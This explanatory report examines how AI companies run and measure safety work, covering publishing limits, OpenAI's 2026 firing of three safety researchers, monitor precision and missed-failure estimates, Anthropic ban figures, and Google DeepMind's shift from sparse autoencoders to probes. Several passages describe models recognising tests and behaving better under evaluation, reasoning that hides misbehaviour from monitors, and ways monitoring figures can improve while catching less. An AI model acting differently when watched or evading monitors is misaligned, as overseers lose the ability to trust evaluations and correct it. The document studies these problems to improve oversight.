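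Strauss and colleagues attribute the gap to commercial incentives and to concern about existential risk, which draws attention to what a model might do by itself. A company may not want to investigate whether its product misleads patients if the answer could be used in a lawsuit or discourage customers. This explanation is plausible, but a count of papers doesn't show whether companies skipped the research or did it and kept it private. Universities did only slightly better, at 6%, which suggests that legal worries aren't the whole explanation. Academics usually can't see the records of live systems, and their field also rewards general findings.

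### Limits on publishing

Companies have several reasons to keep safety research private, and some of them are good. Delaney and colleagues point out that a method that makes a model safer may also make it more capable, so a paper could help competitors or foreign governments. A paper about defenses can also teach attackers how to get around them. Delaney and colleagues consider research on the inner workings of models relatively safe to publish, but they think some work on resisting attacks should stay private. Writing a paper also takes time, and not everyone wants to do it.

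The reasons for withholding work can be hard to tell apart from outside. If Anthropic published the full list of warning signs behind its nuclear classifier, anyone trying to get past it would know what to avoid, so few people would object to keeping the list secret. Google DeepMind's reasons are less clear. Strauss and colleagues found that its publications fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. They cite reporting that the company may be holding papers back for competitive reasons, but they think its shift from pure research toward its Gemini product probably also played a part.

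Limits on publishing can also lead researchers to leave a company. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's work on preparing for very capable AI, left in October 2024 and gave publishing constraints as one of his reasons. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* suggests that OpenAI was restricting what he could say publicly about AI risks. That may be right, but a slow review process that was equally cautious about every subject could also have driven him out. Brundage also disagreed with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about China. He wanted cooperation on AI safety and warned that a winner-take-all race would encourage developers to cut corners. OpenAI has since dissolved his AGI Readiness team, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*.

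In the multi-task model, a limit on publishing works like a cut in b1. With b2 at 0.6 and g at 0.5, cutting b1 from 0.8 to 0.4 doubles the effort on catching failures, from 0.27 to 0.53, and reduces effort on publishable work from 0.67 to 0.13. This might appeal to a manager with a long queue of alerts, but the equations don't account for employees who leave, as Brundage did.

Employers have another reason to impose limits from Holmstrom and Milgrom, who found that a company should restrict outside activities most severely when it has trouble measuring the work it wants done inside. By that reasoning, an AI company would be especially strict with safety staff, whose successes are hard to see. But Holmstrom and Milgrom treat outside activity as a distraction, and for some safety staff, dealing with outsiders is part of the job.

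### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

Korbak, one of the three employees OpenAI fired, had such a job. He was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni was trying to get AI companies to agree to keep their models open to monitoring, which often depends on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Wang was a program manager who helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

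On October 1, 2026, OpenAI said that three safety researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). Sources told the Wall Street Journal that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization (Sinkewicz, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026).

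The three gave their own account a week later. Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted by Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues wrote that the investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was still working out its policies. The letter also says that Balesni had checked with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

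OpenAI had given Wang access to an executive's email for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove her access, but it didn't. According to the letter, she later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it to the executive within minutes. All three denied leaking information for a news article about new model designs that might be harder to monitor. They said the article had undermined their attempts to limit such designs.

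OpenAI replied on October 9 that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several clear violations of its information policies, but gave no further details. It did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

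An outsider can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without exposing the same information or discussing former employees in ways that could lead to a lawsuit. Someone could also break a rule in good faith, especially while the company is still writing it. But the effect on other employees depends more on what they know than on who is right. If they can't tell which conduct got their colleagues fired, the careful ones will probably share less with outside evaluators than the rules allow.

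The case for secrecy is strong during an investigation. Staff tracing a break-in may handle working passwords, unfixed security flaws and details of unreleased models. They also need colleagues to admit mistakes frankly, which people are less likely to do if they expect their messages to be published. Outside evaluators also need to be trusted to keep secrets, because a company that fears leaks will show them less.

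But secrecy lets a company hide embarrassing results along with dangerous ones. Other developers can't guard against a failure they haven't heard of, and the public can't check whether a safeguard works as well as the company claims. Strauss and colleagues make a similar point about live systems, where the logs that outside researchers most need to see, those that reveal bias or manipulation, are also the ones a company's lawyers would most like to keep private.

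Strauss and colleagues propose several levels of access to the data. Approved academics would see limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand records. Companies would get some legal protection in return, much as American banks do when they report suspicious transactions. This would let outsiders check a company's claims without publishing details that would help attackers, although the confidentiality agreements might still prevent auditors from warning the public.

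OpenAI had already promised something similar on September 12, when Altman publicly committed the company to giving independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use their firing as an excuse to retreat from that promise. They also asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. Clear rules would help both a researcher who wants comments on a draft and an on-call engineer who has to decide at night how much to tell another company whose systems are under attack.

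## How each model measures success

A company can reward only the safety work it can recognize. Unlike operations teams, research groups have few events to count, and in 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team decided it needed a measure closer to a score.

### Counting alarms

Suppose people run a million sessions with a company's model in a week, and in 100 of them a user misuses the model or the model does something it shouldn't. Monitoring flags 90% of these bad sessions and 0.5% of the harmless ones. Five measures describe how well the monitoring works.

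| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Share of bad sessions that monitoring flags | 90 of 100, or 90% |
| False alarm rate | Share of harmless sessions that monitoring flags | About 5,000 of 999,900, or 0.5% |
| Precision | Share of alerts that are real | 90 of about 5,090, or 1.8% |
| Coverage | Share of all sessions that monitoring examines | 100% |
| Time to detection | Time from the start of the bad behavior until someone knows about it | Depends on the queue |

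More than 98% of the alerts from this seemingly accurate monitor are false, because harmless sessions outnumber bad ones by about 10,000 to one. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, a week's alerts take about 850 hours, which is full-time work for 21 people. Five reviewers would need more than four weeks to check them, and by then four more weeks of alerts would have arrived.

Catching more of the bad sessions would hardly help the reviewers. If monitoring flagged all 100, precision would rise only to 2%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.05% would raise precision to about 15% and reduce the review work to under 100 hours.

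*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that Google DeepMind built to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests look much like ordinary questions from programmers and security staff, so false alarms are hard to avoid. When the researchers chose the score at which the detector would flag a request, they gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary text.

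Their detector is a probe, a small classifier that reads the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. Because the model computes those numbers anyway, running a probe takes very little extra computation. The best probes were about as accurate as a full language model doing the same job, with less than a ten-thousandth of the computation. In a combined system, the probe classified the clear cases and the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, went to a language model. This system made fewer errors than either did alone, though the error bars were wide.

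Kramár and colleagues also measured the rate of false alarms on each of four kinds of harmless text, and the rate of missed attacks on each of five kinds of harmful text. A single overall rate could have hidden their main problem, that earlier kinds of probe trained on short prompts did badly on long ones.

Time to detection can be misleading too. OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents reviewed each session within 30 minutes of its end, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Coding Agents Monitoring System Tracks Chain-of-Thought for Misalignment* (2026). That is quick for a ten-minute session, but if an agent worked for three days and did something harmful on the first morning, the alert would come more than two days after the harm.

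### Failures nobody noticed

The example assumed a known total of 100 bad sessions. A real operations team knows about the 90 it caught but not the 10 it missed, so it can't work out its detection rate from its own alerts. A red team can plant bad sessions and count how many of them the monitoring flags, but this tests only the kinds of failure the red team thought to plant.

One partial remedy is to compare two independent ways of finding failures. Ecologists do this to estimate how many fish live in a lake: they tag some, release them, and see how many of the next catch have tags. Suppose that monitoring finds 90 bad sessions, staff report 20, and 18 appear on both lists. Monitoring found 18 of the 20 that staff reported, or 90%. If it finds the same share of all bad sessions, the total is:

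90 × 20 / 18 = 100

The two lists together contain 92 different sessions, so about eight bad sessions escaped everyone.

The calculation underestimates the number of failures when both methods find the same easy cases. Suppose there are 400 bad sessions, 100 obvious and 300 subtle. Monitoring finds 90 of the obvious ones and staff notice 20, but neither finds any of the subtle ones. The two lists could still share 18 sessions, as before, and the estimate would still be 100. The team would believe it was catching 90% of failures when it was catching less than 23%.

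IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI's monitor had flagged every incident that employees reported themselves. Taken literally, the formula would turn this complete overlap into an estimate that monitoring missed nothing. But employees are most likely to report behavior that is easy to notice, which a monitor should also be good at catching. The number of reports also matters. If there were ten, a monitor that missed a quarter of all failures would still have about a 6% chance of flagging all ten.

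Another partial remedy is to run many trials before release and work out how common a failure could be even though none occurred. If a failure has probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small values of p, this gives p ≈ 3/n. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the bound is about one in 1,000, which still allows about 1,000 failures in a million sessions. To rule out the rate in the first example, one bad session in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

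The bound also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A company learns little more from three thousand versions of the same question than from a few dozen. OpenAI found with its long-running model that use inside the company can produce kinds of failure that the existing tests don't contain.

Sometimes an AI model behaves differently in tests than it does in use. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior fell to 0%. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, this was because the model had become much better at recognizing tests. After Anthropic's researchers partly suppressed that recognition, the rate was about 8%. Running more of the original tests would have narrowed the uncertainty around the 0% estimate without correcting it.

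### What the published figures show

Anthropic has published figures on banned accounts for each half-year since July 2024, first in *Platform Security* (2025) and then in *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), which it updated in January and July 2026. The table's figures for appeals in the second half of 2025 come from *Public Data. Public Sources*, a No AI Lockout campaign page about account bans that reproduces Anthropic's figures.

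| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Successful appeals | Success rate of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Anthropic's account bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods. The company may have had many more users, more of them may have broken the rules, its detection may have improved, or it may have started banning people for less serious violations. The total doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It also includes accounts banned for breaking the terms of service or for being created in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, so it isn't a count of dangerous uses.

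The appeals are more informative. In each of the last two periods, about 3.5% of banned users appealed, but their success rate more than tripled between the two. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, or it may have reviewed appeals more generously. The 42,000 successful appeals are only 0.4% of the bans, but this isn't the false alarm rate, because most banned users never appeal. If users who didn't appeal had been wrongly banned as often as those who did, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts. The real number is probably much lower, since people with a good case have more reason to appeal.

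Anthropic's child-safety figures are easier to interpret. In the first half of 2026, the company sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US organization that collects reports of child sexual exploitation. Of these, 12,614 came from comparing uploaded files with databases of known abuse material, and 2,018 came from a classifier designed to detect material not yet in the databases. A match with a known image is strong evidence, so most of these reports are probably correct, but nobody knows how much new material the classifier missed.

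OpenAI has released more about its internal monitoring. According to IT Brief UK, the company examined tens of millions of coding-agent sessions over the five months to March 2026. The monitoring produced about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many from red-team exercises, and none of the highest severity. It covered more than 99.9% of the traffic.

These figures are encouraging about the sessions the monitor examined, if it recognized the bad ones. They don't cover activity that OpenAI didn't count as part of that traffic, such as the kind of unmonitored evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Even within the traffic, a 0.1% gap would leave 10,000 of ten million sessions unexamined. IT Brief UK reports that the gap was mainly in custom and local setups, which may be riskier or safer than the rest.

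Comparing flag counts between two models has a different problem, because a monitor may catch a larger share of one model's misbehavior than the other's. Astra received fewer flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, but The Stack reported that OpenAI has also said Astra's written reasoning contains less evidence of misbehavior for a monitor to find. Some of the drop in flags may therefore not reflect better behavior.

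### Papers, citations, replication and adoption

Research groups don't usually have anything like a detection rate. Their paper counts show that they finish projects, and citations show that other people have noticed the results. Researchers are rewarded for both, but neither is good evidence that a finding is correct, let alone that it makes a model safer.

Replication is better evidence because a result that another group reproduces with different models and data probably isn't an accident of the first group's setup. Few people replicate results, as Navaie's pilot suggested, and the second group is not always as independent as it looks.

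Adoption can mean that other researchers take up a method or that a company puts it into a live system. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff work on pragmatic interpretability, the approach that Google DeepMind's team turned to, which shows that the approach is popular. Google's use of probes in the public version of Gemini is stronger evidence that probes are useful, because engineers would have to deal with the false alarms if they weren't. But it would be unfair to judge all research by whether it reaches a live system, because work on dangers from models that don't exist yet has no such system to go into.

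### Google DeepMind's change of direction

Interpretability was a natural field for an argument about measurement, because researchers can propose explanations of what a model is computing but have no known correct explanation to check them against.

Google DeepMind's team used to aim to reverse-engineer models, which means working out a network's algorithms from its internal numbers. The numbers a model computes for a piece of text, called activations, are hard to interpret because each one usually helps represent many concepts.

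For much of 2024 the team worked on sparse autoencoders, or SAEs. An SAE is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Researchers hoped that each item would correspond to one concept that a person could understand. In a common version, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ|fᵢ|

Here x is the original activation, x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it, and fᵢ is the strength of dictionary item i. The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalizes using many items at once, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

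Nanda's team found designs that scored better, but nobody could say what a slightly smaller reconstruction error allowed a researcher to do. A perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful but was very unlikely. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) called the metrics "pretty mediocre" and said he had not learned much in the first half of 2024.

The team then tried SAEs on a task that people outside interpretability would care about. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues used them to detect harmful intent in chatbot requests, including requests disguised with jailbreaks. They compared a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in an activation, with an SAE probe, which could use only one or a few dictionary items. They expected the SAE probe to handle unfamiliar requests better because it would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns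 in the training data.

The probes were trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 others from different sources, with jailbreaks that did not appear in training. Some harmless requests included alarming text to make the test harder. For example, a request might ask the model only for synonyms of the words in the text.

The linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar examples. A probe with one SAE item couldn't learn the training examples. With about 20 items, it did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on new ones. Training the SAEs further on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap. Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions instead of the original activations. These did worse too, which suggests the SAEs were losing information that the task needed.

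SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data. The harmful and harmless examples differed slightly in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and a probe could have learned those differences instead of harmful intent. Correcting the flaw probably helped the linear probes, so the comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. The researchers thought they could have found the flaw without an SAE, given more time.

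One disappointing result on one task would not have changed the team's plans, but others were appearing. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could match SAEs even on tasks where SAEs had at first looked promising, such as spotting poor data. A related post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, warned that better reconstruction might be a poor predictor of usefulness. Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both this project and the team's, so the replication was not fully independent. Smith and colleagues also cited disappointing results from other researchers who had used SAEs to remove knowledge from models or steer their behavior.

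The team made SAEs a lower priority in 2025. By July, Nanda was telling the careers organization 80,000 Hours that he was "a big convert to probes", which he described as simple and boring but effective. In December, the team announced that complete reverse-engineering was no longer its main goal.

The researchers' new method starts with a "North Star", a goal that would help people prepare for very capable AI, such as stopping models from behaving differently when they are being tested. The researchers then choose a proxy task that they can measure on today's models and that should track progress toward the goal. They try the simplest methods first. They can still explore ideas out of curiosity, but they aim to check after about two weeks whether an idea has produced something they can test, and they normally drop it if it hasn't.

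Google DeepMind gave several reasons for the change. Models had begun to show behavior worth studying directly, such as recognizing when they were being tested. Reverse-engineering had made disappointing progress, and the errors in SAEs showed no sign of disappearing. Some researchers also thought very capable AI could arrive within two to five years, so they wanted results that would be useful by then.

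The team's main example was Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real conversation, and subtracted it while the model was working. SAEs did no better than this very simple method. The team acknowledged that the subtraction might have changed more than the model's belief that it was in a test, and so caused some of the bad behavior. They didn't think this had happened, but a proxy task can hide this sort of problem.

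Within two months the team had published its work on probes for Gemini, which seems a good result for the new approach. The work also shows why one successful test isn't enough. Linear probes had detected harmful intent almost perfectly in the earlier experiment, but existing probe designs performed poorly on long inputs like those in real use. Even the improved probes did not much reduce the success rate of determined attackers.

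The team is still a research group by the earlier definitions. It distinguishes proxy tasks from applied work, in which the task itself is the goal. In the Gemini project, though, the researchers were working with false alarms and missed attacks, as an operations team would.

### Can discoveries justify themselves in advance?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected in the comments on the announcement. He argued that it is almost impossible to say beforehand how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton couldn't have predicted what mechanics would do for the world, nor could Darwin have predicted what the theory of evolution would do, least of all before they had their theories. If they had considered only plans that would be useful within ten years, they might have worked on something else.

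Ngo also worried that researchers who always ask which small improvement is most useful might stop trying to understand intelligence, and that the next generation might not know anyone had ever tried.

Rohin Shah, who works with Nanda at Google DeepMind, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. The team concedes that the objection might be right and that some researchers should follow their curiosity without a proxy task. But it expects that too many people will choose that kind of work anyway because they enjoy it.

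The examples of Newton and Darwin are less decisive than they seem, because we remember them for succeeding and have forgotten most of the people who spent decades on theories that led nowhere. The team also accepts a falsifiable prediction as a proxy task, even if it has no practical use. Newton's theory of gravity would have easily met that standard by accounting for the orbits of the planets, though he might have found the two-week check-ins harder.

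Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, made a different case for complete understanding. Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving a personal view, compared the pragmatic approach to changing a program's settings until it runs. The fix may work, but nobody knows when it will stop working. A researcher who understands why a safety method works is more likely to know whether it will also work on a very different model.

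Gao also denied that ambitious research lacks measurable goals. A researcher who thinks they have found the circuit behind a behavior (the parts of the network that produce it) can disable everything else and see whether the behavior survives. There has been progress by this kind of measure. A well-known explanation from 2022 needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, while newer work explains behavior of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison isn't quite fair, however, because the newer work used models that the researchers had built to be easy to understand.

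Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests Gao could think of. This leaves plenty of room for improvement, but it weakens the incentive to use stricter tests, because a paper that passes one may look no more impressive than an older paper that passed a weaker one. Gao wants the field to give more credit for rigor.

In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh worries that the pragmatic approach will displace understanding even where researchers want both understanding and better safety scores. If managers judge work on a model's internals only by whether it improves a safety score, it has to compete with simpler methods that take less effort. Only work that beats those methods will survive, whether or not it teaches anyone something about the model. This is a real danger. A method that loses to a simpler one can still be worth a paper if it teaches researchers something,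 but a group would have to decide to count that as success.

In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) expect pragmatic work to have an effect sooner and to apply more easily to large models. They expect ambitious work to take longer but to hold up better against a model that is trying to deceive people. They don't favor either approach overall. Their expectations are judgments rather than measurements, and most results from ambitious work still come from small models. The pragmatic approach is the better choice for a company that has to release a model next month, but a good score on today's proxy tasks won't guarantee that a future model has no hidden harmful behavior.

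### Better numbers without better safety

An operations team can improve several of its figures while missing more failures if it raises the score at which monitoring sends an alert. Suppose that, after the change, monitoring in the first example flags 50 of the 100 bad sessions and only 50 harmless ones. Precision rises from under 2% to 50%, review time falls from 850 hours to 17, and the reviewers can now deal with every alert on the day it arrives. Missed failures also rise, from ten to 50.

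The average time to detection may also improve when monitoring gets worse, because it includes only detected failures. If monitoring stops finding the subtle cases that used to take weeks, the average falls. Coverage reaches 100% as soon as a company attaches a monitor to every session, even if the monitor is useless. A team can raise its detection rate on planted cases by planting easy ones, and tests built from past incidents can also be too easy, even if nobody intended that. The number of bans is the easiest figure to increase, since a company can just ban more people.

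Research measures have similar problems. A group can raise its paper count by splitting one finding across three papers. Papers that explain why a result is wrong still add to its citation count. A replication that uses the same flawed test will probably repeat the mistake, and researchers can adopt a method because it is fashionable or comes with convenient software. Sparse autoencoders, for example, attracted a large share of the field's effort before anyone had shown that they could detect harmful requests better than a linear probe.

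Automated scoring makes it even easier to mistake a better number for progress. Some researchers have a language model explain the items in an SAE's dictionary and then score how well the explanations fit. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that most of the variation in the scores comes from how this process is set up. Smith and colleagues found that a simple average can hide dictionary items that are active very often but that nobody can interpret. Barez and colleagues warn that if developers use such scores to improve the next model, the scores may approach their maximum without any gain in understanding.

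Proxy tasks can mislead researchers too, and Google DeepMind advises them to keep looking for ways their own tasks could do so. It gives the example of a lie detector that recognizes only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. The detector would do extremely well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss a model that was deceiving people strategically.

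## Who is hired and how their time is divided

A researcher who looks for flaws in a proxy task needs different experience from an analyst who works through a queue of alerts, and AI companies advertise the two jobs separately. A job post describes only what a company hopes a new employee will do, but it gives outsiders some idea of how the company distinguishes the two kinds of work.

### What the companies ask for

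In June 2026, OpenAI had openings in San Francisco for both research groups and operations teams. According to its job listing *Researcher, Misalignment Research*, the new hire would build demonstrations of how AI systems can go wrong, turn them into repeatable tests and study why safeguards fail. OpenAI wanted a strong research record, which could include software or internal work as well as papers, but did not require a doctorate.

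OpenAI's *Global Safety Response Operations Analyst* describes a job resolving the most urgent cases involving users. The team works around the clock, and its analysts may see sexual or violent material. OpenAI wanted people who could switch often between cases and keep their "composure under pressure".

Anthropic divides its operations work between engineers and analysts. The engineers described in its job posting *Software Engineer, Safeguards* build systems that detect abuse and sometimes respond to it automatically. Analysts then review the cases that need a person. For *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Cyber Harm* (2026), the company wanted people who knew how attackers work and had already reviewed content or investigated abuse in large volumes. Its researchers' work is less narrowly defined. The possible projects in *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* include training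 a model to defeat the company's own safety techniques.

Members of Google DeepMind's main team on severe AI harms generally choose their own projects, according to the team's 2025 hiring post, as long as they can find collaborators and convince Rohin Shah, one of the team's leaders, that the work could plausibly help. Managers assign more of the tasks in the part of the team that carries out the company's safety framework. Shah guessed that his own views drove about half of the team's priorities, though he called this "a completely made up number".

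Shah also gave the example of asking candidates in an interview whether an AI assistant that learned about its own training would try to manipulate it. The question has no correct answer, and interviewers want to see how a candidate thinks about it. Anthropic's enforcement analysts have to meet standards of accuracy and consistency, so two of them should ideally reach the same decision about the same account.

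| Post | Past work wanted | Publishing | Out-of-hours work | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI misalignment researcher | 4+ years in red-teaming, security research or similar | One of the duties | No mention | $295,000–$445,000 |
| OpenAI safety response analyst | 5+ years in content moderation, fraud or similar | No mention | On-call shifts, including nights and holidays | $189,000–$210,000 |
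| Anthropic alignment researcher | Some AI research; papers a bonus | Contributes to papers and talks | No mention | $315,000–$340,000 |
| Anthropic Safeguards engineer | 5–10+ years in software | No mention | No mention | $320,000–$425,000 |
| Anthropic cyber enforcement analyst | Security and high-volume review | No mention | Possible on weekends and holidays | $285,000–$330,000 |

OpenAI's lowest salary for the misalignment researcher is $85,000 above its highest for the analyst. But research doesn't always pay more than operations. The table's figures for Anthropic's researcher and engineer date from January 2026, when the top of the engineer's range was $85,000 above the researcher's. By March, the range in Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026) was $350,000 to $500,000. Companies seem to pay for scarce technical skills in both kinds of team, and they pay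 analysts the least.

A job may involve on-call work even if its posting doesn't mention any. OpenAI advertised the research job before the Hugging Face break-in, and since the break-in its alerts have paged researchers as well as security engineers. Anthropic's *Safeguards Analyst, Human Exploitation & Abuse* mentions on-call duty across the company's policy and enforcement teams, while the cyber posting mentions only weekend and holiday escalations.

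Both companies also advertise for hybrid teams. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* describes research projects that typically last three to six months and shorter sprints to put monitoring systems into use. OpenAI expects members to publish when their results would help the wider field. In April 2026, Anthropic described a new team, Safeguards Labs, with about three researchers for every software engineer. Its members choose their own projects and test prototypes on a portion of live traffic. They hand the good ideas to the teams that run Anthropic's safeguards and drop the rest.

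### Why urgent work wins

Because other teams run the finished systems, researchers at Safeguards Labs should have fewer alerts to answer. A team that runs what it invents finds it harder to protect time for long projects. Google has faced this problem for over twenty years in site reliability engineering, the work of keeping services such as Search and Gmail running. Google's *Being On-Call* reports that an incident takes six hours of work on average, including finding the cause, repairing the damage and writing the post-mortem.

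Suppose a team of eight works 320 hours a week and handles 20 incidents, which take 120 hours and leave 200 for projects. In two weeks, the team could finish a 400-hour project that would halve the number of incidents. If the service doubles in size and incidents double with it, they take 240 hours a week, and the same project takes five weeks. At 53 incidents a week, the team has only two hours left for projects, and this one would take 200 weeks.

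This can happen without anyone making a foolish decision, because alerts have to be answered the same day and project work can nearly always wait.

Google's *Identifying and Recovering from Overload* describes a team in Zürich that got into this state. It took on several noisy new services just as two people left. Alerts increased so gradually that the team didn't notice at first, and a new rule required engineers to resolve lower-priority problems within three days. Their manager, who ran two other teams and took no on-call shifts, disagreed that they were overloaded. Some engineers burned out or fell ill, which left more work for the others, and the team's promotion rate fell to its lowest ever.

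### Google's cap on operational work

Google limits operational work to half of its reliability engineers' time. They spend the rest on engineering projects, especially software that reduces operational work. Google's *Introduction* explains that the company measures how engineers spend their time and steps in when a team stays over the limit. It may add staff without giving the team new duties, or send the extra work to the product's developers. The developers then fix more of the bugs and take on-call shifts until operational work falls below half of the team's time. This also gives developers a reason to build products that break less often.

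On-call duty can take up at most 25% of an engineer's time, within the 50% allowed for operational work. Google normally has two people on call at once, so a team at one site needs at least 2 / 0.25 = 8 engineers. In extreme cases a team can "give back the pager", leaving the developers to answer every alert until the product is more reliable.

The cap seems to work fairly well on average. In Google's *Eliminating Toil*, engineers reported spending an average of about 33% of their time on repetitive operational work, but individual answers ranged from none to 80%, so some people were well over the cap.

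An AI company could copy the rule, but it would have trouble reassigning the extra work. Google can send it to developers because their software often caused the problem. Much of a safety team's load comes from people trying to misuse the model, and the company can't hand the work back to them. The model's developers could review some of the cases, but they might be too lenient because they would be deciding whether to block users of their own product.

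Google also tolerates some failures. If a service should work 99.99% of the time, the remaining 0.01% is an "error budget" that developers can use for risky launches. The Zürich team recovered partly by silencing alerts about known problems, typically for a day and sometimes for a week. A safety team could silence alerts about spam accounts this way, but silencing alerts about biological weapons for a week would be reckless.

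Google averages the 50% limit over a few quarters or a year, so a busy month is acceptable if a quieter one follows. Anthropic released new versions of Claude so often in 2026 that its staff may not have had many quiet months.

The protected half of the week would also be harder to defend. A reliability engineer can tell a manager that a project will reduce next quarter's alerts, but someone studying deception in future models usually can't point to a similar near-term benefit, so their project is easier to postpone when the queue is long. Google says that even its own system needs strong support from management.

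A cap would probably suit safety engineers who can automate parts of their own work. It would do less for analysts whose whole job is review, and it would require more staff. The 850 hours of weekly review in the earlier example would take 43 people instead of 21 if each could spend only half the week on it.

### Pay, promotion and burnout

Freedom to publish is part of what a research job offers, and there is some evidence of what scientists will give up for it. Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, surveyed 107 biologists with doctorates who had received 223 job offers between them. Stern compared different offers to the same person, because the best scientists may get both higher pay and more freedom, which would make a simple comparison of salaries misleading. This left 66 people with 166 research offers, of which 123 had the data needed for the salary analysis.

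In its simplest form, the comparison was:

ln(salary) = a + b·P

Here a differs for each scientist and represents how much employers in general will pay that person. P is 1 if the employer allows publication and 0 if it doesn't. Stern estimated b at −0.27. Since e^−0.27 is about 0.76, an employer that allowed publication offered roughly a quarter less. When Stern ignored the differences between scientists, b was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero.

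The estimate is uncertain because it depends on the roughly one dozen offers, less than 10% of the total, that didn't allow publication. The discount also became smaller and only marginally significant when Stern left out university jobs, which are the least like a job at an AI company.

For *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists what salary they would need to accept industry jobs with different publishing rules. Many cared little about publishing, and some considered it a burden. The more able scientists tended to want more money to give up publishing. A secretive company might therefore save on salaries by hiring people who don't mind secrecy, but it would risk missing some of the best researchers.

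Neither study covered AI safety, and the job posts can't make up for that. OpenAI pays the researcher, who publishes, more than the analyst, who probably doesn't, but few people could choose between those two jobs. A fair test would compare offers to the same researcher from companies with different publishing rules.

The AI companies don't explain in their posts how employees earn promotion. Google warns its reliability engineers that they "can't make a career out of grunge", although it rewards tedious work that has a large benefit. Reviewers at an AI company could face the same problem. If managers promote people mainly for finished projects, good reviewers will want to stop reviewing. The company could give reviewers time for projects, or promote them for the quality of their decisions.

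Burnout is another risk. The engineers in Zürich burned out on software alerts, and a safety analyst may also have to deal with disturbing material. Google prefers to split an on-call team between distant sites so that nobody works at night, because night shifts damage people's health. It gives engineers time off or extra pay for out-of-hours duty, but caps the pay so that nobody takes on too much. OpenAI's safety response team is also global, but the company expects its analysts in San Francisco to work some nights.

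Researchers can probably move between AI companies more easily than analysts, because their papers are public and an analyst's best cases are usually confidential. Google DeepMind's team also helps outsiders build a publication record; over a year, about ten of its members mentored around 50 external researchers, producing about 25 papers. Analysts more often bring experience from other industries, such as fraud prevention. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) concluded that people with expertise in dangers such as explosives were choosing private companies over government.

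### How many people work on safety?

Public figures on team sizes are vague, and companies don't count the same people.

| Team | Date | What is known about its size |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, all safety staff | July 2026 | "Hundreds", with 32 openings for work on specific harms |
| Anthropic, Safeguards Labs | April 2026 | "Small", with about three researchers per engineer |
| Google DeepMind, AGI Safety & Alignment | February 2025 | No total; about ten members did substantial outside mentoring |
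| OpenAI, safety team | February 2025 | No total; Google DeepMind guessed that it was once about the size of its own team |

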